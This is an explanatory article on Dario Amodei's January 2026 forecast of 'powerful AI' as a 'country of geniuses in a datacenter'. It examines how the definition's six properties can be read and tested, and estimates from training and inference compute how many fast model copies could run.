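# Dario Amodei's January 2026 forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

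## The January 2026 essay and what it predicts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for an AI system that does not yet exist. It would be a single model, more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work many times faster than a person. Amodei introduced the phrase in October 2024 and used it again in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. There he wrote that such a system, which he calls "powerful AI", could be one to two years away.

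Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics, worked on AI at Baidu and Google, and became vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left in 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic (2026) gives its mission as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

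Amodei sees Anthropic's models before anyone outside the company does, and he cites "how even the next few months of models are shaping up" among his reasons for expecting fast progress. He also has a financial interest in the forecast, because Anthropic's value depends heavily on the belief that AI will soon do far more than it does now. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, described the essay as partly "a novella-length marketing message", though he did not accuse Amodei of insincerity. A warning about danger is a less obvious sales pitch than a promise of cures, but both make the product look good if they claim it will soon outdo Nobel laureates.

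### A darker companion to an optimistic essay

Amodei published the essay on his personal website on 26 January 2026, a few days after appearing at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The advance copy that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column received was 38 pages long. The title comes from a scene in the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilisation one question, it would be how it survived its "technological adolescence".

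Amodei wrote the earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), partly to correct the impression that he was a pessimist. He almost entirely set aside the question of when powerful AI would arrive, assumed it would be reasonably soon, and asked what the following five to ten years could bring in medicine, poverty reduction and government if everything went right. The 2026 essay uses the same premise and definition of powerful AI to discuss what could go wrong.

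Amodei says he wrote the essay to "jolt people awake", an attempt he calls "possibly futile". He complains that many US policymakers see nothing to worry about and that enthusiasm for AI's opportunities has replaced concern about its risks. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the intended reader was someone who knows the basics, has not thought hard about them, and will listen because of who Amodei is. Kahn pointed out that Amodei had been voicing most of the warnings for years, sometimes in milder language and with longer timelines, but thought the essay might contain his most explicit prediction yet of when AI would match people.

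### The terms behind the forecast

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The program's rules for choosing the next token come from training rather than from a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science published in February 2026, describes a model as layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better. The first and largest stage of training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

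Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a task, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People sometimes judge the outputs, but for mathematics and code a program can often check the answer, so the model can practise on a great many problems without a person marking each one.

Running a trained model is separate from training it. The developer can load the same weights onto as many chips as it owns or rents, and each running session, called an instance or copy, works on its own task. This matters for the forecast because training requires a huge number of chips, which can run instances once training ends. An instance becomes an AI agent when the developer gives it tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and lets it plan and act over many steps.

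The scaling laws are the main reason anyone thinks progress in these systems is predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a model's loss, a number that is high when the model predicts text badly and low when it predicts well. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power used in training ("compute" for short). The curve is a power law. For compute it has the form

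L = k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is compute, and k and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Multiplying compute by ten therefore always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. If α were 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, a range of over ten million to one. Amodei was one of the ten authors, all but one of them listed at OpenAI alone, and three of the others later founded Anthropic with him.

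However, a model's loss, or average prediction error, can fall steadily while its ability at a particular task jumps or stalls. Amodei now states the law more broadly than the 2020 paper did, writing that with more compute and more training tasks, AI gets "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". This claim describes a decade of experience across the field, and the loss curves alone do not establish it.

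The time horizon is a more direct measure of skill. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Amodei cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which put Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours. That is how long the tasks take skilled people, and the model may take more or less time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this kind of measure doubles roughly every seven months for software tasks.

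Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which is then better at building the next AI. Amodei believes this loop has already started at Anthropic, because AI writes much of the company's code, but he does not claim that it runs without people.

### The forecast in five parts

What Amodei predicted in January 2026 comes to this:

1. Capability: a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", able to work alone for days or weeks at a time. This compresses a definition with six properties.
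2. Number of copies: the computing resources that trained the model can run "millions of instances" of it.
3. Speed: each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software holds it up.
4. Date: "as little as 1–2 years away", which from January 2026 means between January 2027 and January 2028, though possibly "considerably further out". The date is for the technology's existence, and he expects many of its effects on society to come later.
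5. Confidence: a "decent chance" of arrival within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few.

Amodei argues that if "the exponential continues", AI "cannot possibly" need more than a few years to overtake people at nearly everything. He writes that this continuation "is not certain, but now has a decade-long track record supporting it".

Amodei applies "cannot possibly" only to what follows if the trend in AI progress continues, and he calls that condition uncertain. If progress slowed sharply, the sentence could still be true, but the forecast would fail. The sentence also puts the result only within "a few years". To shorten that to one or two, Amodei relies on the feedback loop. He says the trend by itself "probably underestimates the likely rate of progress", because AI is already speeding up the work of building its successors. Someone could reasonably accept the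 argument from the trend, doubt the one from the feedback loop, and expect a later date than his.

Amodei gives no percentages. A "decent chance" might mean one in five or one in two, so if powerful AI hasn't arrived by January 2028, that would be only mild evidence against his forecast. Its absence several years later would be strong evidence, because he gave a "very strong chance" that it would arrive by then. Early in the essay he also writes that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", yet a few paragraphs later he describes how likely powerful AI is.

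Mowshowitz stressed that Amodei had written "could", not "probably will be". He put his own odds of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10%. He also worried that Amodei had been less careful in other settings that month, and that people would remember the prediction without the hedge. Some coverage had already dropped it. Kahn reported Amodei as writing that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and Axios attributed to him a "strong belief" that the world would face his country of geniuses within a year or two.

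### Fifty million geniuses

The essay's most quoted number, 50 million, comes from a thought experiment rather than the forecast. Amodei offers the experiment as the best way to get a handle on the risks. He asks the reader to imagine that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, with a population of "say, 50 million people", all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The country takes ten mental steps for every one that another country takes. In the scenario, the reader is the national security adviser of a major state and must assess the new country. Amodei expects that a competent adviser would call it the gravest security threat in a century, and possibly ever.

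The analogy makes an abstract capability easy to picture by presenting it as a foreign power, a kind of threat governments already know. Amodei admits that it is imperfect, because the motives of AI systems could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. It is loose in other ways too. He does not explain how he arrived at the figure of 50 million. In the same passage he describes AI as running "hundreds of times faster than humans", above the 10 to 100 times in his definition, but then gives the imaginary country an advantage of only ten to one. The country's inhabitants are 50 million separate people, whereas his definition describes copies of one model, some of them perhaps specialised by further training.

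The definition includes a testable claim about hardware, that the cluster of chips used to train such a model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. Amodei says this fits the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Press accounts almost immediately conflated the definition with the thought experiment, which makes no claim about hardware. The headline of *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had Amodei saying that "every AI cluster" will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which he did not write. A test of the forecast should therefore use the figure of millions of copies rather than the 50 million.

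Amodei draws all five of the essay's categories of risk from the adviser's situation, so each depends on a system of roughly this power. If such a system arrives decades later than he expects, or is much weaker, the risks he describes would be far less urgent.

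## What "powerful AI" means

Amodei says "powerful AI" because he dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most mental work. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He thought a science-fiction tone made people take claims about AI less seriously, and he disliked hearing company leaders talk about a post-AGI world as if they were prophets. His complaint about imprecision was fair. Business Insider reported at the time that OpenAI's goal was "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", that Google and Meta said they had the same goal, and that no company had defined it more specifically.

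Amodei also proposed the name "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". It is narrower than his definition, which also covers writing novels, making videos and giving people instructions, but it suggests which abilities matter most to him.

Amodei's definition lists six properties. It is based on what the system can do, so the system could be designed or trained differently from today's language models, and could consist of several models working together.

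### The six properties

Amodei's definition requires a system to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He uses intelligence to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He says such a system could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. A reasonable test would be whether it regularly produces work that specialists rank with the best in most of these fields, without a person supplying the main ideas.

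The comparison with a laureate is imprecise. Nobel Prizes reward discoveries, which can depend on years of experiments and some luck, and no Nobel Prize exists for programming, mathematics or engineering. A prize-winning biologist may be a poor programmer, so outperforming a laureate at programming could be easy. Outperforming programming's equivalent of a laureate would be very hard, and Amodei's examples suggest that he means this higher standard. He does not say how many fields count as "most" or what makes a field relevant.

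**Interfaces.** The system has everything a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It can use these to order materials, direct experiments, and give people instructions or follow theirs. Anyone can check whether a model has these interfaces, but Amodei also says the system does "all of these tasks" with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". This is the most demanding requirement in the definition because it covers every task, whereas the intelligence property covers only most fields. Read literally, it excludes a system that outdid every living scientist but directed a team slightly less well than the best human manager.

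**Autonomy.** Given a task that takes "hours, days, or weeks", the system does it independently, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, noted in its November 2025 article *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that this could mean either the time a skilled person would need or the time the AI itself spends working.

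The difference is large. If a copy works ten times faster than a person, it would finish a person's 40-hour week of work in four hours. In a full week of working day and night, it would do 1,680 hours of human work, or 42 working weeks. Amodei also gives no success rate. The four-hour time horizon he cites for Claude Opus 4.5 is measured at 50% reliability, which few employers would accept from a person.

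A practical test would be to give the system an assignment that would take a good employee several weeks, and see whether it finishes the work about as often as the employee would, with about as many questions. The assignment should be a whole piece of a job, because Amodei warns that writing all of the code and doing a software engineer's job from end to end are "very different things". Engineers also test software, install it, manage the computers it runs on and revise the product.

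**Physical control.** The system has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei doesn't specify how skilled it must be, so a model that could run a routine procedure in an automated laboratory would arguably qualify. He says it could design its own robots only "in theory", so the definition doesn't require that ability. In practice, what the system could do would depend on how much of the world's equipment can be controlled by computer, although people could also carry out physical tasks for it. In the 2024 essay, Amodei imagined AI telling humans which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students.

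**Copies and speed.** Amodei requires that the chips used to train the model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. The developer does not have to run that many. A brilliant model would not meet this requirement if each copy needed so many chips that the developer could run only a few thousand.

**Teamwork.** Each copy can work on its own task, or the copies can collaborate "in the same way humans would", perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Instances of a model already run independently, but collaboration is harder to judge because Amodei does not say on what scale it would happen. Five copies dividing up a report would count, and so would a hundred thousand running a research programme. The phrase "country of geniuses" suggests something much closer to the research programme. A good sign of collaboration on that scale would be that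 adding copies to a large project keeps improving the result, as adding capable people to a well-run organisation can.

### A drug-discovery project

A system could pass the intelligence test but fail the autonomy test. Suppose a company wants a new drug. Someone must pick a protein to target, design molecules that block it, have a laboratory make and test them, and revise the designs until one candidate is ready for human trials.

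A system would have the intelligence Amodei describes, at least in this field, if it could answer every scientific question in the project better than a Nobel laureate. Given the data, for example, it would pick the most promising protein and explain a result that had baffled the company's chemists.

But the project lasts for months, and much of the work does not come as clear questions. A supplier might send the wrong chemical, or two batches of cells might give different results. The system has to notice the problem, remember which molecules it tested on which batch, decide what to repeat, and drop a promising idea when the evidence counts against it. If it loses track after two days, a person has to run the project and bring it one question at a time, even if it answers each one superbly.

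Even a low error rate could cause this. Suppose the project has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is

p^100

A system that has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 independent steps right has about a 37% chance of getting them all right. To raise that to 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. In real projects, though, a good worker catches and fixes mistakes, and a system that does the same can manage long tasks without being almost perfect at every step.

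Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on autonomy as well as intelligence. In 2024 he described a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including designing experiments and getting them run, and contrasted it with AI as "merely a tool to analyze data". The system in the example does more than analyze data, but it does not yet do everything a biologist does.

A slow project would not prove that the system had failed. Animal experiments can take months and human trials often take years, and Amodei says in his definition that the physical world may slow the system down. Powerful AI could therefore exist for some time before it produced an approved drug.

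### How the wording changes

The January 2026 essay repeats the 2024 definition almost word for word, but Amodei dropped the notes explaining what he meant by intelligence and where his speed figure came from. Between the two essays, Anthropic (2025) gave a shorter version to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked for advice on a national AI plan.

| Property | Essays of 2024 and 2026 | Submission of March 2025 |
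|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "Smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | "Matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines |
| Interfaces | All those of a remote worker, used with more skill than the most capable people | All those of a person doing digital work, with no standard of skill |
| Autonomy | Does tasks of hours, days or weeks alone | Reasons through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks |
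| Physical control | Operates tools, robots and laboratory equipment by computer | Much the same |
| Copies and speed | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Not listed |
| Teamwork | Copies work separately or together | Not listed |

A single slow, expensive model that equalled Nobel Prize winners in science could have all four properties in the submission and still fall well short of the definition in the essays. Anthropic probably meant to summarise Amodei's definition rather than weaken it, because the submission also uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and refers readers to his 2024 essay. But the government received the four-property version, and Anthropic listed the same properties when it publicly announced the submission.

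Elsewhere in the 2026 essay, Amodei describes AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything", which is a higher standard than his own definition. A system that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and programming, could still fall short of this standard if it was worse than many people at negotiating a treaty or telling a joke. The inhabitants of his imaginary country are more capable still, far surpassing every statesman as well as every laureate.

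Amodei does not give separate dates for these levels. In a footnote he gives AI that is "more capable than everyone" the same one-to-two-year timeline as powerful AI. He seems to regard the phrases as describing roughly the same system. It is fairest to judge the forecast by the six properties, since he introduced them to be precise about the level of AI he meant.

Amodei has kept using the term since then. In June 2026 he wrote of "what I've called Powerful AI", and again also called it a country of geniuses. He used the term more loosely in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), when he referred to a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". The phrase there could cover any very capable system.

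### Greenblatt's test

Apart from the figures for copies and speed, the definition has no measurements in it. Two people could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was powerful AI. Greenblatt tried to fix this by asking what kinds of work such a system could take over. He concluded that it could do three things:

1. It could carry out AI research with no human help, or almost none, and make progress at least about as fast as human researchers would.
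2. In most relevant scientific fields, it could do all or virtually all of the research work that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory or at least the large majority of them, once someone had given it enough background.
3. It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Amodei did not expect the AI to do all of this work everywhere at once, because there might not be enough computing power. He guessed that there would be enough for more than a quarter of the remote white-collar work in the United States, if chip owners used their chips for it and regulation allowed it. It would not count as a failure if the AI occasionally asked a human about priorities.

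Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously could not do any of these things by the start of July 2027. He wanted a clear test partly because of Anthropic's incentives. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he wrote that he was less worried about Amodei making overly aggressive predictions than about Amodei not admitting when they turned out wrong.

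The deadline comes from March 2025, when Anthropic announced that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, then extended it to the first half to be generous. The January 2026 essay, published after his post, gives a later window of one to two years, which runs to January 2028. If powerful AI clearly hasn't arrived by July 2027, the 2025 prediction will have failed, but Amodei's newer forecast will still have half a year left.

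Amodei's definition does not mention automating AI research or office jobs. Greenblatt inferred both from the high level of ability it describes and from the number and speed of the copies. A remote job is a set of tasks done through a computer. If a system does such tasks better than the best people, works unsupervised for weeks and exists in millions of fast copies, it is hard to name a remote job it could not do. AI research is an obvious candidate because much of it is programming, mathematics and engineering, all of which Amodei lists.

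Amodei's own statements support all three inferences, so Greenblatt's test, though demanding, is no stricter than Amodei's standard. On AI research, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that one generation of AI might be building the next autonomously within one to two years, the same period he gave for powerful AI. On science, he said in 2024 that he meant AI that could "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". On jobs, he wrote in the 2026 essay that powerful AI would be "technologically speaking, enough to do most or all jobs".

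A defender of the forecast could argue that "powerful AI" might refer to a range of ability, with the six properties describing the middle or top of the range and the prediction referring to the bottom. Greenblatt acknowledged this possibility but rejected it because the March 2025 submission describes a similar system. However, the submission doesn't mention the copies or their speed, and he based his inferences partly on these, so the objection has some force against the 2025 prediction. It has much less force against the January 2026 forecast, because Amodei restated the full definition there and attached the date to it.

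Another possible dispute concerns variety. A large company employs people who think in different ways, while a million copies of one model may all miss the same thing. If research requires that variety, the system could do any single job in a laboratory but not replace the whole staff. Greenblatt considered this reading and thought it did not fit the phrase "country of geniuses". The teamwork property also supports his view, since Amodei says that the copies can collaborate as humans would.

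Outsiders may also have to wait before they can apply the test. Anthropic predicted only that powerful AI would exist, and a company could use such a system internally before selling it. Greenblatt still expected strong public evidence within a short time. He thought AI research would be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies, because those companies will try to automate it as soon as they can. Other professions would take longer, since someone has to give the system the background knowledge each job needs.

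### Uneven abilities

The definition assumes that a model has one overall level of ability. Today's models are much better at some things than at others, and their strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. A model might surpass the best mathematicians years before it could manage an ordinary office project. There may then be no clear moment when "powerful AI" arrives, and people who judge by the strongest skills could announce it years before those who judge by the weakest agree.

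Amodei replies to this in a footnote. He accepts that models have a different profile of strengths and weaknesses from humans, but says they are "advancing fairly uniformly along every dimension", so an uneven profile "may not ultimately matter". If every skill keeps improving at a similar pace, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level.

This is a reasonable argument that powerful AI will arrive eventually, but it gives much weaker support for the date. Suppose the weakest necessary skill is two years of progress behind the strongest, and both improve at the same rate. The weak skill will then reach any given level two years after the strong one. A two-year lag hardly matters in a twenty-year forecast, but it could be as long as the entire period in a forecast of one to two years. The footnote would support an early date only if the gaps were small, or if developers could close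 them faster than the general rate of progress.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei argues that developers can fix their models' weaknesses. AI companies measure what each new model does badly, and customers report more problems after its release. The developer then collects tasks that show the weakness and trains the next model on them. He gives the example of image models that used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. Many people thought this flaw was inherent to the technology, but he writes that "pretty much every such weakness gets addressed quickly", often within a few months.

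The method works best when a weakness is easy to spot, such as the wrong number of fingers, and easy to turn into training tasks. A model's judgement in the second month of a drug project is much harder to assess, because the answer may not be known until the project ends, and each example takes months to collect. Greenblatt expects a "long tail" of skills like this, which full automation requires but most moderately long tasks do not, and which current training methods have particular trouble teaching. He says AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating all of them. He also thinks AI's help with research will close the remaining gaps faster than people might otherwise expect, so he disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long the last part will take.

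Small gaps in what AI can do also matter a lot for jobs. In 2024 Amodei wrote that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, the other 10% will keep people employed and make them more productive. By the same reasoning, a system that can do 90% of a scientist's work is an extremely useful assistant but cannot yet run the laboratory without the scientist.

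## How many copies, and how fast

Amodei's definition gives figures only for the number of copies and their speed, and his thought experiment uses different ones. At the low end of the definition, a million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as 10 million people. The imaginary country's 50 million inhabitants would match 500 million people at the same speed. At 200 times human speed, in line with the "hundreds of times" that Amodei also mentions, they would match 10 billion, more than the world's population. He may have chosen the country's ten-to-one speed advantage to be cautious, but it can't be an allowance for slow laboratories or paperwork, because he is counting "cognitive" actions.

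### From training to running

Two rules of thumb give the number of copies that a training cluster can run once training ends.

Let N be the model's active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for each token. (Many models use only some of their weights at a time.) Running the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N per token, because the training algorithm must also work out how to change each weight, which costs roughly twice as much again. If the developer trains the model on D tokens over T seconds, the cluster performs

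6ND / T operations per second.

Dividing by the 2N operations needed to run the model for one token gives the number of tokens the cluster can produce, assuming it works as efficiently as it did in training:

3D / T tokens per second.

If each copy produces r tokens a second, the number of copies is

n = 3D / (T × r).

A model's size doesn't affect how many copies the developer can run on the hardware used to train it. A model twice as large takes twice the computing power to run, but the developer also needed twice the computing power to train it on the same data in the same time.

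If the developer trains on 50 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster can then produce about 17 million tokens a second. That is enough for 1.7 million copies at 10 tokens a second each, or about 170,000 copies at 100 tokens a second. Combining the 1.7 million copies with the speed of 100 tokens a second would overstate the cluster's output tenfold.

Comparing this with Amodei's figures requires expressing human speed in tokens too. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 a second. By that measure, 10 tokens a second is close to human speed, 100 is roughly ten times as fast and 1,000 is roughly a hundred times as fast. The cluster in the example could therefore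 run 1.7 million copies only if they thought about as fast as people do. At ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, it could run 170,000.

Amodei used an easier comparison in a note to his 2024 essay, basing the speed on reading and writing. He estimated that a model could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds. For a page of 500 words, that is about 33 tokens a second, nearly 40 times as fast as someone typing 40 words a minute. The example cluster could run about 500,000 copies at that speed, which is closer to "millions" but still short of it. Thinking speed seems the fairer comparison, because today's models do much of their thinking by writing it out.

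### The same calculation with 2026 hardware

Epoch AI counts chips in "H100-equivalents", using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. It estimated in 2025 that 480,000 H100-equivalents could do about 10^25 operations a day when running models, assuming the chips use only 5% to 30% of their theoretical capacity. The largest known data centre in 2026, according to Epoch AI, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and draws 1.1 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, it could do about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a day.

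How many tokens that produces depends on the model's size, which the leading companies keep secret. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At that size, each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations, and the data centre could produce between 280 million and 1.7 billion tokens a second.

The model could also be much larger. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which this data centre could perform in about a month at the rate above. If the developer used all of those operations to train a model on 50 trillion tokens, it would have about 1.7 trillion active parameters. The data centre could produce about 51 million tokens a second with that model.

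| Cluster and model | Tokens per second | Copies at 10 tokens a second (about human speed) | Copies at 100 (about 10 times) | Copies at 1,000 (about 100 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 50 trillion tokens in 100 days | 17 million | 1.7 million | 170,000 | 17,000 |
| Largest 2026 data centre, 1.7 trillion active parameters | 51 million | 5.1 million | 510,000 | 51,000 |
| Largest 2026 data centre, model the size of GPT-5 | 280 million to 1.7 billion | 28 to 170 million | 2.8 to 17 million | 280,000 to 1.7 million |

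The middle speed is a normal assumption for today's agents. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blogger's estimate, allows each "digital employee" 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second.

At that speed, the largest data centre of 2026 could already run millions of copies of a model the size of GPT-5, but not of the larger model. Nobody knows which is closer to the size of powerful AI. But Amodei's date for the hardware is about 2027, and computing capacity is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's total capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the largest data centre also tripled in a year, it could run about 1.5 million copies of the larger model at ten times human speed. So the lower end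 of Amodei's speed range looks achievable on roughly his schedule. Millions of copies at a hundred times human speed would need either a fairly small model or far more hardware.

### Hidden reasoning and memory

These figures treat one of the model's tokens as equal to one token of human thought. But models often write long chains of hidden reasoning, some of which is wasted. Epoch AI therefore tried a second method, using METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically spent between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, a copy would need to generate 28 to 280 tokens a second to keep up with a person, and ten times as many to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. Between 100,000 and 6 million copies of the table's GPT-5-sized model could then run at ten times human speed, rather than 2.8 million to 17 million.

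Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers on the tasks its AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The blog 01.me estimated 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the blog assumed each worker would use about 2.9 million tokens a day, twelve times what Epoch AI allowed for human thought. Any count of "AI workers" depends heavily on the number of tokens assumed per worker.

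The 2N rule counts arithmetic but not memory access, and a chip generating text often spends more time fetching data than calculating, because it must read the model's weights from memory for each new token. Operators reduce this overhead by running many sessions together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. A larger group reduces the chip time needed per token but slows each session. Very fast copies have to run in small groups, which wastes much of the chips' arithmetic capacity, so speeding up each copy from 10 to 100 tokens a second can reduce the number of copies by more than nine-tenths.

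Each session also needs its own memory. The chip keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text the copy has handled so far, and reads it to generate each new token. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on commercial AI systems, and its test of AI chips uses sessions of up to a million tokens. The cache grows with the text, so copies that work for weeks, as Amodei's definition requires, would put more strain on memory than copies that answer short questions.

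Hardware makers are reducing this problem. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed a measure that includes memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast based on arithmetic alone would have missed much of that growth.

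### The world's supply of copies

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, took up Amodei's phrase and asked whether AI could supply a country's worth of labour within a few years. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make, so they used projected memory shipments between 2025 and 2027 to estimate how many chips of a recent Nvidia type that memory would support. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once, counting one continuously running session as one agent.

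Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises the full report's estimate of 33 to 171 million agents using today's most capable models. Because agents can work around the clock, these would supply as many working hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could postpone some of this capacity.

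That is the whole world's supply, and no company owns all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company with a tenth of the hardware could run roughly 3 to 17 million agents, which fits Amodei's "millions", but it would need all of its chips rather than one training cluster. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article is wrong to claim that every cluster would match 50 million laureates, because three years of the world's chip production would support only between two-thirds of one country that size and about three and a half of them.

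A company would also want its chips for other things. In the *Compute Forecast* behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, the leading company uses only 5% to 10% of its computing power to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. The forecast still projects about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of the company's computing power. It reaches those figures by assuming that most of the copies run on chips specialised for running models, and that the AI makes itself considerably more efficient. Both assumptions are plausible, but a cluster built for training would not have the specialised chips, so this is a more favourable case than the one in Amodei's definition.

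Paying customers want copies too. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, a company that wanted millions of copies for its own research would have to turn away a lot of business. Li and Bye also see a risk that chip production will outrun demand and leave a glut of agents.

### Bigger training runs and falling prices

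The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). The number of copies can grow more slowly, because in the formula above model size cancels out, leaving only the amount of training data and the length of the run. If developers split a fivefold increase evenly between a larger model and more data, each grows about 2.2-fold, and so does the number of copies at a given speed. The rest of the increase goes into making each copy more capable. Reinforcement learning makes the calculation harder, because the model generates much of its own practice material and the 6ND rule no longer accounts for all the computing used in training.

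Once a model exists, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop that is far steeper than the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year, and cites work that found a drop of only about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark.

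If running costs fell as fast as these prices, a company that could run only 170,000 copies of the first powerful AI could run 2.2 million copies of an equally capable one a year later on the same budget, or about 0.9 to 1.7 million at the slower rates. These estimates might be too high, because prices fall partly as developers build smaller models that pass the same tests, and a small model that matches a large one on multiple-choice science questions may do worse on a month-long project. Still, the first system with the required intelligence would quite likely run as hundreds of thousands of copies at first and reach millions later. Until then, it would not strictly meet the definition of powerful AI.

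The shortfall might make little practical difference. The post *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind current AI progress, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 10,000 employees in total. Even 170,000 copies, each as able as the best of those people and ten times as fast, would be an enormous workforce by comparison.

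### Whether copies add up to a country

Amodei's copies would start out nearly identical, unlike the people of a country. Suppose one attempt at a research problem has a 10% chance of success. If 50 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. But if 50 copies all fail because of the same mistaken assumption, the 49 attempts after the first add nothing. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model's output is partly random and different instructions can lead copies to try different approaches.

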